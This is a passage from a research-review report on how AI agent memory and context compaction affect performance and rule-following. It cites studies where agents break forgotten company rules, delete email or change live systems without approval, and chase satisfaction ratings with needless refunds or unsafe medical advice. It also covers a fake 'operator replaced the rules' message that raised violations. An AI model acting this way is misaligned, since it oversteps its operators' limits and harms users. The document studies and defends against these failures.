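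The other possible explanation is bad prompting. An automatic optimiser searched for a better prompt for an agent with a collapsed memory, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning. That is sensible advice for puzzle strategies but would be bad advice for a rule such as "send no mail outside the company", and the office assistant's file contains both kinds of entry.

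### Agents that choose how to manage their notes

In these tests the harness told the model when to consolidate. Perhaps a capable agent would do better if it could decide for itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with the largest reasoning budget each model allowed. The agents could read, revise and delete their notes as they liked while they worked through a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles. These are the shares they solved of 50 test puzzles:

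| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from its notes at its peak and ended 10 points below its score without them. DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended below its starting level, GLM 5.2 returned to its starting level, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept 8 of the 18 points it had gained. All four models peaked by step 128.

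Luck may account for part of the falls from the peak. The best of several measurements is usually a lucky one, so some decline would appear even if the memory's true value never changed. With 50 puzzles, GPT-5.5's fall of 12 points amounts to six puzzles. The same objection applies to a broader test in which Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the drop from peak to step 400 for seven published memory systems and found a drop for every system in at least one setting. Some drops were too large to dismiss as luck, such as the 50 points ACE lost on AppWorld with the small model GPT-5.4-mini. LangMem, another of the seven, had no drop on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5.

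In another test, agents could keep a raw record, delete one, or consolidate several into a lesson. They filled their store of raw records to the limit and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to consolidate every time. Almost all of the benefit came from the raw records, since agents with only the lessons did no better than agents with no memory, and switching off consolidation entirely did not hurt performance.

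In a set of repeated runs with a memory update after each puzzle, GPT-5.4 scored 49.0% when it could choose whether to consolidate and 43.2% when it had to. With an update after every eight puzzles, it scored 39.8% with the choice and 47.8% without it. These results don't show that models know when to summarise, so letting the agent decide is a weak substitute for keeping the records.

### Which part of an update does the damage

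During an update, the model's first summary of a record may omit something, old lessons may bias how the model reads the new record, or the model may damage old lessons when editing them. To separate these problems, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 puzzles in the same order, one per update, and restricted what the model could see or change during the update.

| What the memory consists of | Accuracy at step 400 |
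|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons the model can add, rewrite and delete | 43.2% |
| Append-only lessons, old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Lessons the model can add and delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Append-only lessons, old ones hidden during the update | 70.0% |
| Raw records with correct solutions | 76.6% |

The difference between the scores for append-only lessons (50.0%) and in-place rewriting (43.2%) could be chance. The 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is as large as the difference itself, and the 50.0% has no reported measure of spread.

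Letting the model add and delete memory entries but not edit them is a better test of rewriting, because it differs from the default in only one respect. This memory scored 64.0%, 20.8 points more than the default. With eight puzzles per update, the same change raised accuracy from 47.8% to 66.0%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step and that deletion helps, and these two comparisons support them. Deletion helps because an append-only list also preserves every bad lesson. Human reviewers can also judge an added or deleted entry much more easily than small edits within a paragraph.

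Hiding the old lessons from the model during the update raised the append-only score from 50.0% to 70.0%. Apparently an early mistake influences how the model interprets later puzzles, even when the model can't edit old lessons. But because the model couldn't see its old lessons, it couldn't avoid repeating them. With eight puzzles per update, it accumulated 4.83 times as many entries as the version that could see them, and the entries eventually exceeded the context window.

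It is less certain that the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, is the loss from the very first summary, as this account implies. The raw records that produced the 76.6% accuracy contained solutions as program code. When the records described the solutions in words, accuracy was 70.4%, practically the same as for the best lessons. So part of the gap may arise because code is more useful than prose for writing more code.

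### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

The puzzles came from a generator, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues knew the true rule behind each one and could trace bad lessons to their causes. The puzzles fall into six families based on which objects in the grid the rule selects, such as the largest, those of a certain colour, or those inside a frame. Each family can be combined with different changes to those objects, such as recolouring them or hollowing them out.

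To draw a lesson from several puzzles, a model first has to identify which ones belong together. When GPT-5.4 was free to keep raw records, it eventually built a store that covered all six families, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to consolidate every eight examples, it often merged puzzles from different families into one lesson.

In one run, after ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, the memory contained a single entry. The entry was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then posed a new puzzle whose only rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids with eight lines of code. With memory, it mistook the objects it should have erased for a frame, looked for things inside it, and got all ten grids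 wrong. A reviewer would have found no error in the entry, because it was a good lesson about one family of puzzles, and the fault was that the memory had no entries for the other five.

Rewriting a lesson can remove the condition that limits where it applies, as when the office assistant shortened its note to "send reports as PDF". In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent in tasks where it had to clean the object first, and the interference grew with further rounds of consolidation. In ScienceWorld, an agent that kept one memory across a sequence of 15 tasks finished 203 points behind one that built a fresh memory for each task. A language model that graded the entries found about five times as many overgeneral ones in the shared memory, and about twenty times as many that it classed as garbage. Unlike the difference in points, these ratios depend on the grader's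 judgement.

The third fault, overfitting, arises when the stream of tasks is too narrow. After many puzzles from one family, the memory described the particular examples instead of the strategy behind them. Performance stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. An overfitted memory would therefore pass the natural check for overseers, which is to rerun old tasks after the memory changes and see whether the agent still succeeds.

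Besides losing information, the model sometimes made it up. In a run of 200 puzzles, Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, hoping it would remove bad lessons. Two of the five entries in the final memory described a type of puzzle that didn't exist, in which the solver had to straighten letter-like shapes by shifting a stroke. The description was detailed and confidently worded, and no one could have told from it alone that the puzzle type was invented. Because the researchers had kept the failed attempts, they could trace the idea to a line of code that recurred in them.

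Some faults of this kind are easy to repair. One memory for WebShop contained a workflow that encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that entry raised the success rate. Finding which entry to delete was harder, and the researchers could check their guesses with an automatic score.

### The case for consolidating anyway

Raw records do well, but like any append-only file, they eventually outgrow the context window, which is a reason not to abandon lessons. In one of the padding tests, 1,200 solved ARC-AGI puzzles took up about 733,000 tokens, or roughly 610 each, so about 1,600 would fill a window of one million tokens. The puzzles are small and self-contained, and a record of an afternoon's office work is far longer.

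Having the records in the context window doesn't guarantee that they help, either. In the same padding test, GPT-5.4 scored only 43.4% with 400 randomly chosen solved puzzles in its prompt, compared with 76.6% with raw records in the main experiment. Differences between the set-ups may explain the gap, but it is still a reason not to assume that any agent that keeps all its records would score 76.6%.

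ACE also provides direct evidence for lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that ACE averaged 59.4 on AppWorld, against 46.0 for an agent with as many worked examples in its prompt as would fit. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE themselves, it came first in some AppWorld comparisons. In one, with Qwen3.5-27B and access to correct answers, ACE reached 76%, against 73% for the full set of records and 66% for no memory.

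In most of their other comparisons, however, the records won. These are the averages of four repeats on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (reusable routines) | 69.0% |
| ACE | 75.3% |
| Records of past tasks | 91.1% |

Before the comparison in these benchmark tests, a model had condensed each record separately into a short description, a tidied-up account of the steps, and some guidelines. The tests therefore compared summaries of single tasks with lessons that combine many tasks. This suggests that summarising isn't harmful in itself. A summary of one task that is never merged with others or edited later seems to keep most of what the agent needs, and it takes less space than the full trace.

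GPT-5.4 also did better when it consolidated its lessons less often. It scored 43.2% at step 400 when it had to update them after every puzzle, and 59.0% when it updated them after every 32 puzzles. Zhang, Lin and colleagues think larger batches make it easier for the model to tell which puzzles belong together. Larger batches also suit an approval gate, because a person would have about 13 changes to review instead of 400.

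They recommend keeping the raw records as evidence and consolidating selectively, and later, instead of after every interaction. ACE doesn't really conflict with this, since its main innovation was to stop the model from rewriting old lessons. The disagreement is about what the agent should read when it works. In ACE it reads lessons, which may well be right for tasks with many reusable rules, such as how a particular app expects its commands. Zhang, Hu and colleagues themselves say that other tasks need only a brief instruction. Whichever the agent reads, people need both the lessons, to get an overview of 400 records, and the records, to check a lesson against its source.

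### When the facts change

Keeping everything is also risky. If the sales team moves its meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, an append-only file will contain both days, and both entries will be equally relevant to a question about the meeting. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outdated entries can make a memory worse than having no memory.

Append-only memory can be worse than no memory. In the first simulation, an agent picks a tool for each of 160 tasks, divided into four phases. In the third phase a different tool becomes the correct one, with no visible sign of the change. In that phase an agent with append-only memory succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, and an agent without memory in 30.9%. In a second version with real data files, the rates were 20.3% and 29.8%. In a third test, where users' preferences reversed, the agent with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the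 time and the agent without memory 83.7%.

The condition for this is simple. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry and η the probability that it follows the entry once it has seen it. Let b be the gain in success from the entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

If an agent retrieves the old entry 80% of the time and follows it in half of those cases, the rest of the memory must add more than 40 percentage points to make up for it.

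In the first two simulations, replacing old values with new ones did no better than append-only memory. The system stored only successful choices. After the change, the agent kept using the old tool and failing, so it had no new success to replace the old entry.

TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts each entry. With s supporting and f contradicting observations, it estimates the probability that the entry still holds as

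q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to revoke well-established entries, since one with 40 confirmations would need 95 contradictions. TEPA therefore also revokes an entry if its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes. The agent can no longer retrieve a revoked entry, but the entry stays in an archive, where a person can inspect it and the system can reinstate it if the facts change back. In both tool simulations, TEPA succeeded in 95.0% of tasks during the reversal.

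These three tests used fixed programs as the agent instead of a language model. This isolates the effect of the memory but doesn't show how often a real model would follow the outdated entry. A model that sees two meeting days with dates attached might well pick the later one. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a separate test on questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with either TEPA or simple replacement. They gave no figure for an agent without memory in that test, so the finding that append-only memory can be worse than none comes only from the simulations.

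TEPA did worse than append-only memory on a version of the test with very long histories, scoring zero against 35.0%. In the preference test, a TEPA variant that tries out new entries before using them succeeded 91.0% of the time over all four phases, with no reliable difference from an agent without memory. TEPA also relies on labels to identify entries about the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of these labels, success during the reversal in the first simulation fell from 95.0% to 77.7%.

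Such a label is easy to define for the sales meeting, since a new day is clear evidence against the old one. It is harder to define for the rule about outside mail. The assistant might receive ten requests in a week to write to customers without anybody having withdrawn the rule, and a system that counted those requests as contradictions would revoke it.

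## Experiments on rules that disappear when an agent's history is summarised

An agent's score on puzzles or household tasks doesn't show whether it would still obey a rule such as "send no mail outside the company". In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) directly measured how compaction affects obedience. In Chen's opening example, the rule is the office assistant's own. An agent refuses to email a contract to an outside lawyer and sends it to a colleague instead. It then works through many files and messages, the harness compacts its history, and somebody asks it again to email the contract to the lawyer. The summary doesn't mention the rule, and the agent sends the contract.

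### Nine tasks that end in a forbidden request

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, turns this story into a test. Each episode begins with a message that states a rule. Many harmless messages follow, until the history is long enough for compaction. The agent then receives a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. The request includes all the information the agent needs, and the agent has to answer with a single tool call, so it can't fail simply because it lacks information. The harness never carries out the call. A program checks it for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain, so nobody has to judge whether the agent misbehaved.

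Five of the tasks use company rules that a model could not guess. These rules forbid email to outsiders, email in any language but English, status reports by email, deployments outside one region, and purchases above $100. The other four use general safety norms that forbid deleting production data, reading a secret key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logs.

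Seven models did each task three times under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. The conditions included having no rule at all, having the rule in full view, and compaction. Only 189 episodes tested plain compaction, 27 for each model. These are the shares in which the agent did the forbidden thing:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
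| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule it could see, but after one compaction the overall violation rate was 30%. In a larger run with five of the models and six repeats per task, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). The interval is narrow enough to rule out luck, but it applies only to these nine tasks and doesn't show how other rules would fare.

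Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction (16 violations in 27 episodes) than with no rule (10), and suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal while leaving out the reason to refuse it. This may be true, but the difference could be chance. Across all seven models combined, violations after compaction stayed well below the level without a rule.

### Tracing the violations to the missing rule

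To test whether lost rules explained the violations, Chen used a separate language model to check whether each of 405 summaries still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary didn't. The 405 episodes include some in which somebody deliberately tried to get the rule removed, which can work even on models that otherwise keep it.

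A simple keyword search across all seven models gave similar violation rates, 1% for agents with the rule and 43% for agents after losing it. The second figure is close to the 47% for agents that never received a rule, so an agent that has lost a rule seems to behave much like one that never had it, and often does the right thing anyway.

The labels are noisy. The keyword search and the model judge disagreed on 17% of the episodes they both covered, and when Chen used three more judges on a subset, one of them marked every summary as having lost the rule. But random labelling errors would usually shrink the gap between the two groups, so they are unlikely to have produced it.

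This correlation could have another cause. Models that write poor summaries may also be worse at following rules, or long sessions may make any model more likely to break them. Chen tested these possibilities on GLM-5.1. With an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens that included the rule, GLM never broke it. With a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, GLM broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to zero. This is the best evidence in the paper that the missing rule causes the violations, because nothing else in the summary changed.

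The test of length is less convincing, because 5,900 tokens is short for a working agent. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used histories of about 100,000 tokens with a rule in the first user message. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it. With the whole history in view, it chose correctly in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the type of conversation. Without any rule, it did so in 46% to 51%, which is about chance. When they compacted the history and put the rule after the summary, it chose correctly more than 93% of the time. So a rule can lose most of its effect in a long session without any compaction, because it is far back in the history. For a weaker model, a short summary with the rule beside it may be safer than the full history.

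Chen also separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. These are the violation rates on the five company rules, with 15 episodes per cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main test evidently came from its summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in about half the episodes. The agent also matters once the rule is gone. Among agents working from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5 of 15. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser and not the agent therefore goes a little too far. But if a company tests one model and then has a different one write the summaries, it has not tested the combination it is using.

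### Company rules and safety norms

The average violation rate does not show how much the two kinds of task differed. Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points on the company rules and 6 points on the safety norms, a ratio of 8.3. Increases on the company rules ranged from 33 to 67 points and were largest for the rules on language and outside email. On the safety norms, the increase was 14 points for deleting production data, 10 for reading the secret key, and zero for the other two.

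The ratio is imprecise because the six points on the safety norms represent only five violations in 84 episodes. One more violation would have lowered the ratio to about 7, and one fewer would have raised it to about 10. But the difference between 50 and 6 points is far too large to be due to chance.

The likely explanation is that developers train models to refuse to disclose a social security number, so a model follows that norm even when its context doesn't mention it. A model can't learn from that training that a particular company forbids purchases above $100. An agent that had lost all its employer's own rules would therefore pass a standard safety test, which uses requests that nearly every company would forbid. To check whether the office assistant still has the rule about Ms Lindt and the 5,000 euros, somebody has to ask it to pay an invoice.

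Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a related pattern in real work. They took 44 sessions in which people used a coding agent, extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction began, and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of requirements about what to build, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

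This difference is in what the summary contains, whereas Chen's company rules and safety norms differ in what happens once the rule is gone. Both effects apply to the rule about outside mail. The summary is more likely to omit it because it is a prohibition, and the model then has nothing to fall back on because the rule is specific to the company. Both papers suggest that models probably write summaries to get on with the task, which rarely requires a prohibition. The expected-loss calculation for rare rules supports the same conclusion.

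Where the harness puts the rule also matters. Chen gave three of the models the same company rules through four channels and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool, such as a policy document that the agent had opened. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the operator's opening instructions, because the harness in these tests did not compact that message.

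The result for memory entries is awkward for anyone who oversees an agent by reading its memory file. Compaction doesn't change the file on disk, so a diff would show no change and a rollback would restore nothing. The harness would have to reload the file after every compaction.

### Longer summaries and repeated compaction

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short because developers are advised to compact aggressively. With a 15-word limit, 23% of summaries kept the rule and the agents broke it 28% of the time. With a 300-word limit, 88% kept it and violations fell to 7%. The main result of 30% is therefore close to the worst in this range. The rule also came at the very beginning of the session, where it is most likely to be lost. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, a summary kept 36% of rules from the start of a long history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

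However, each episode in the main test had only one compaction, and a long-running agent may go through dozens. When Chen repeated the compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Salle and colleagues tested OpenCode, the coding agent from the experiments on self-managed notes, under conditions closer to normal. Summaries had no strict word limit, and the prompt included an instruction to record "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". The agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the automatic verdicts and mostly agreed with them, so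 these counts are more trustworthy than Chen's survival labels.

The loss slows with repeated compaction. After ten compactions, 36% of the rules were left, compared with about 3% if each compaction had removed rules at the rate of the first. Differences between models probably explain much of the slowdown. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Rules can therefore vanish without Chen's tight word limit, but a good summariser can keep most of them.

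Wang and colleagues report much worse retention, an average of 17%. That average covers very different methods, including two that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The best combination of model, prompt and conversation kept 98% of the rules. They also told the summariser explicitly to preserve every lasting instruction. On their hardest set of conversations, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, which is still far too low for a rule that somebody depends on.

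People are unlikely to notice such losses from the quality of the work. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier and more often did not measurably affect task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their files to find out what they had built and what remained to be done, but none of the files contained the rules.

Chen also tried the memory components of published agent frameworks, with 20 episodes per test. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of episodes and GLM in 70%, although GLM had preserved every rule when it wrote its own summaries in the main test. DeepSeek broke the rule every time with a component from Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the latest messages. A method that keeps the oldest and newest messages and cuts the middle had no violations in a separate comparison. But the rule was in the oldest message, and this method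 would cut a rule added halfway through the day.

### When a missing rule leads to a violation

Salle and colleagues found that agents began breaking the rules of the programming task before the first compaction, when the rules were still in view, so losing the rules did not start the cheating. They suggest that the cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent already copying the original program has little reason to write "no copying" in its summary.

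*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models in 90 runs, some of them with the relevant rule missing or damaged. None of the agents proposed a forbidden action. This may be because the final request was neutral, something like "finish the repository maintenance", and didn't call for anything the rule forbade. In Chen's benchmark, every episode ends with a request for something the rule forbids. The 38% for lost rules is therefore the risk when an agent receives such a request, and the risk over a working day also depends on how often that happens.

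In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) built simulated jobs such as sorting a mailbox, repairing a database and buying from a supplier, each with limits on what the agent could do without approval. They varied how urgent the job was, whether the summary omitted the limits, and whether the agent had a tool that would let it overstep them. The agent could always finish the job within the limits or ask for help. They counted a run as loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something in the simulation.

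In 1,200 runs with five models, agents with such a tool lost control 9% of the time when they could see the limits and 55% when the summary had left them out. Without the tool, the rate was necessarily zero in both cases, because the agent had no way to carry out a forbidden action. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% among agents that had the tool but not the limits, and one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

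The same pattern held in ten further kinds of job. The agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were missing. When the limits were restored and everything else was unchanged, they lost control in none of another 250 runs. Ying and colleagues then tested whether shortening the history is harmful by itself. For four of the ten jobs, they compared the full history, a summary that kept the limits and a summary that omitted them. The agents lost control in 87% of runs with the summary that omitted the limits, and in none with the full history or the other summary.

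So a summary can be safe if it includes the limits. The 62% is a fairer estimate of the effect across different jobs than the 87%, which comes from the four jobs with the highest rates in the earlier test. In addition, 200 of the 300 runs in the comparison that produced the 87% were reused from earlier parts of the study. The researchers left the limits out on purpose, so neither figure shows how often a real summariser omits them.

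A summary can also misstate the task, as in the example of a failed software update. The operator asked the agent to inspect the failure and plan a return to the previous version, but not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the person responsible if a trial run failed. The trial run failed. The summary without these limits gave the objective as recovering the service and added that a direct route back was available. The agent took that route and changed the live system. When the limits were appended to the same summary, the agent asked for permission.

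Ying and colleagues describe this as an agent that keeps its goal and loses its boundary, although the goal also changed, from preparing a plan to recovering the service. A summary that said "prepare a plan" might have stopped the agent even without an explicit prohibition, but the experiment didn't test this. Reviewers should therefore check how a summary describes the task as well as whether it includes the rules.

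Wang and colleagues found the same shift when a model wrote the summary and nobody meant it to omit the rule. Their experiment was modelled on a real incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user told it only to carry on, and in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. In one session that they describe in detail, the summary gave the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, rather than suggesting deletions. Santos-Grueiro's neutral requests had no such effect, so it probably matters a good deal whether the summary itself points towards the forbidden action.

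The studies by Chen and by Ying and colleagues are preprints, and both rely on simulated tools and jobs designed around a forbidden action. Their percentages can't be used to predict how often a company's own agent will break a rule. But by removing and restoring the same text, the studies do establish that losing a rule can be enough to change what an agent does.

### Pinning

The remedy that Chen tested is to keep the rules away from the summariser. Pinning works in four steps:

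1. The harness identifies the standing rules and copies them into a separate store.
2. When it compacts the history, it leaves that store alone.
3. It inserts the rules word for word after the new summary.
4. It checks that the resulting context still contains them.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, but that only helps when the operator controls the system message and knows the rule in advance.

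A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so that the office assistant refuses to email even colleagues. Chen tested this with seven permitted requests that resembled the forbidden ones, such as an email to an internal address or a purchase below the limit. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of them, and agents with the rule in an uncompacted history completed 90%. With 84 episodes per condition, this is decent evidence that pinning doesn't interfere with ordinary work, at least when the rule draws a clear line. A vague rule, such as "Be discreet about the merger", would be a harder test.

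A person or a program still has to identify the rules, and Chen notes that pinning works only for rules that the harness can extract as a quotation. Wang and colleagues automated the identification with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules they had planted, and agents with the list chose the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time. Rules about actions, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf, were missing most often, at 12%. A list like this is short enough for a person to read and correct, which would be a sensible use of an approval gate. The procedure as described removes duplicates but has no step for deleting a rule that the user has withdrawn.

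The list of rules can also grow too long for the space available. Santos-Grueiro simulated 48 cases with limited space for the rules. In 25 of them, a harness that inserted as many applicable rules as would fit went ahead with an incomplete set and gave no warning. When the harness first checked whether the whole set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases. Stopping is inconvenient, but it lets a person decide which rules matter.

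Agents can break rules even when the list is complete. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule to the agent after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. In the first study by Ying and colleagues, agents that could see their limits still overstepped them 9% of the time. These results are another reason to back up the rule about outside mail with a hook.

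The hardest problem is withdrawing a pinned rule. Companies change their rules, so the agent has to accept some updates, and in an ordinary harness those updates arrive as text alongside everything else the agent reads. When Chen added a recent message falsely claiming that the operator had replaced the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as the operator's and stating that no message could override them reduced the rate only to 10%. The label is also text, and the model has no reliable way to tell whether a message that contradicts it comes from the operator.

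Chen concludes that the authority to change a rule has to come through a channel outside the text. In the office, this could be a settings page that only a manager can open and that the harness reads directly. Even an official-looking message in the mailbox saying the ban on outside mail was over would then not change the pinned list, and the harness could keep enforcing the ban until the manager changed the setting.

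## Experiments on conduct that shifts as memories accumulate

The office assistant's conduct can get worse even if its file loses nothing. Suppose it adds four accurate notes in a month. Two record that suppliers thanked it for paying their invoices within the hour, and two record that other suppliers complained when it waited for Ms Lindt's approval. A reviewer would have no reason to reject any of these notes, but together they suggest that waiting for approval is a mistake. If the assistant then stopped waiting, this would be behaviour drift, a change in conduct that comes from an agent's accumulated memory while its model stays the same.

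In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the broader term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads an agent to behave in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in memory and also in retrained models, self-made tools and automated workflows.

### A coding agent that refused less often

SE-Agent is a coding agent that turns its past attempts into strategies, which it stores as memory for later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, for three rounds on 50 real software problems. They then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware, first without the memory and then with it in the context window. Without memory, the model refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% succeeded. With memory, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. The other 25% of requests made with memory were neither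 refusals nor successes, probably because the model wrote code that was incomplete or didn't work.

Refusals fell from 159 to 87, a drop far too large to be chance. The memory came from repairing ordinary software, so it's unlikely to have contained anything malicious. But the prompt also changed when memory was added. It had originally told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant, and now it also told the model to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues didn't test the longer prompt with an empty memory, so the added instruction may have caused some of the drop. The wording clearly has some effect, because refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1% when the prompt described the memories as references only and told the model to decide independently.

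Meanwhile, the share of software problems the agent solved rose from 46% to 60% in a test on 50 problems, so a company that tracked only this number would have considered the new memory an improvement.

A different memory system had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-72B, a weaker model that had learned from programming exercises, cutting its refusal rate from 46.3% to 11.9%. Shao and colleagues also gave agents 30 tasks with a broken tool and counted how often they invented a result. With memory, two models each invented a result in three more tasks than without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

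### Learning to seek good ratings

In another experiment, the memory recorded how people had reacted to the agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained six past episodes, three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. In customer service, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and gave the past success rate of each kind of action, which was high for refunds and low for explanations. The new customer asked only what the exchange policy was, and an agent misled by its memory issued a refund.

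Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues a score instead of the purpose the score is meant to measure. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told a person with a gunshot wound to go to an emergency room, and noted that this advice had received poor ratings.

The paper tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. None of these models acted unsafely without memory, but with memory they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. In a run that human judges checked, unsafe responses ranged from 13 out of 40 for GPT-5 to all 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper lists GPT-5 among the models that acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases, but that figure fits the average across models better than it fits GPT-5's 13 out of 40.

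A reviewer who read the record of one successful customer-service case would have seen only a refund and a satisfied customer. This supports the idea that records can mislead an agent as a set even when each one is plausible. But the researchers wrote these histories, and the prompt told the agent to treat a high score as success, so the results don't show how often ordinary work produces such a one-sided memory.

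Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service to test whether the pattern could arise without anyone writing it in. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the agent, and each rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on ten queries. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. They concluded that the agent had learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings.

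This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one simulation and ten queries. Shao and colleagues don't report deleting the record of the refund to see whether the agent recovered. It's also unclear how the simulated customers chose their ratings, because the evaluator's prompt printed in the paper reserves high scores for a sales representative who lies about a drone, which doesn't match the refund scenario.

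### Eleven newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the four scenarios on eleven newer models. Some of them had also worked on the first study, so this isn't an independent replication. They describe agents that fill their own memories, but each of the 40 cases came with a list of past experiences, as before. These are the average shares of unsafe responses across the eleven models:

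| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception to the averages, giving no unsafe response in any scenario, with or without memory. The other ten models were unsafe in at least 90% of the customer-service cases once they had memory. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate there rose from 0% to 100%, but it stayed at 0% in finance. A capable model can evidently resist a misleading history, although forty cases are too few to show that Claude would always do so.

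Sales differs from the other scenarios because ten of the eleven models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory. Memory made them worse, but anyone who saw only the 81% unsafe rate with memory would blame memory for behaviour that was largely there from the start. The first study's finding of no unsafe behaviour without memory therefore doesn't hold for the newer models.

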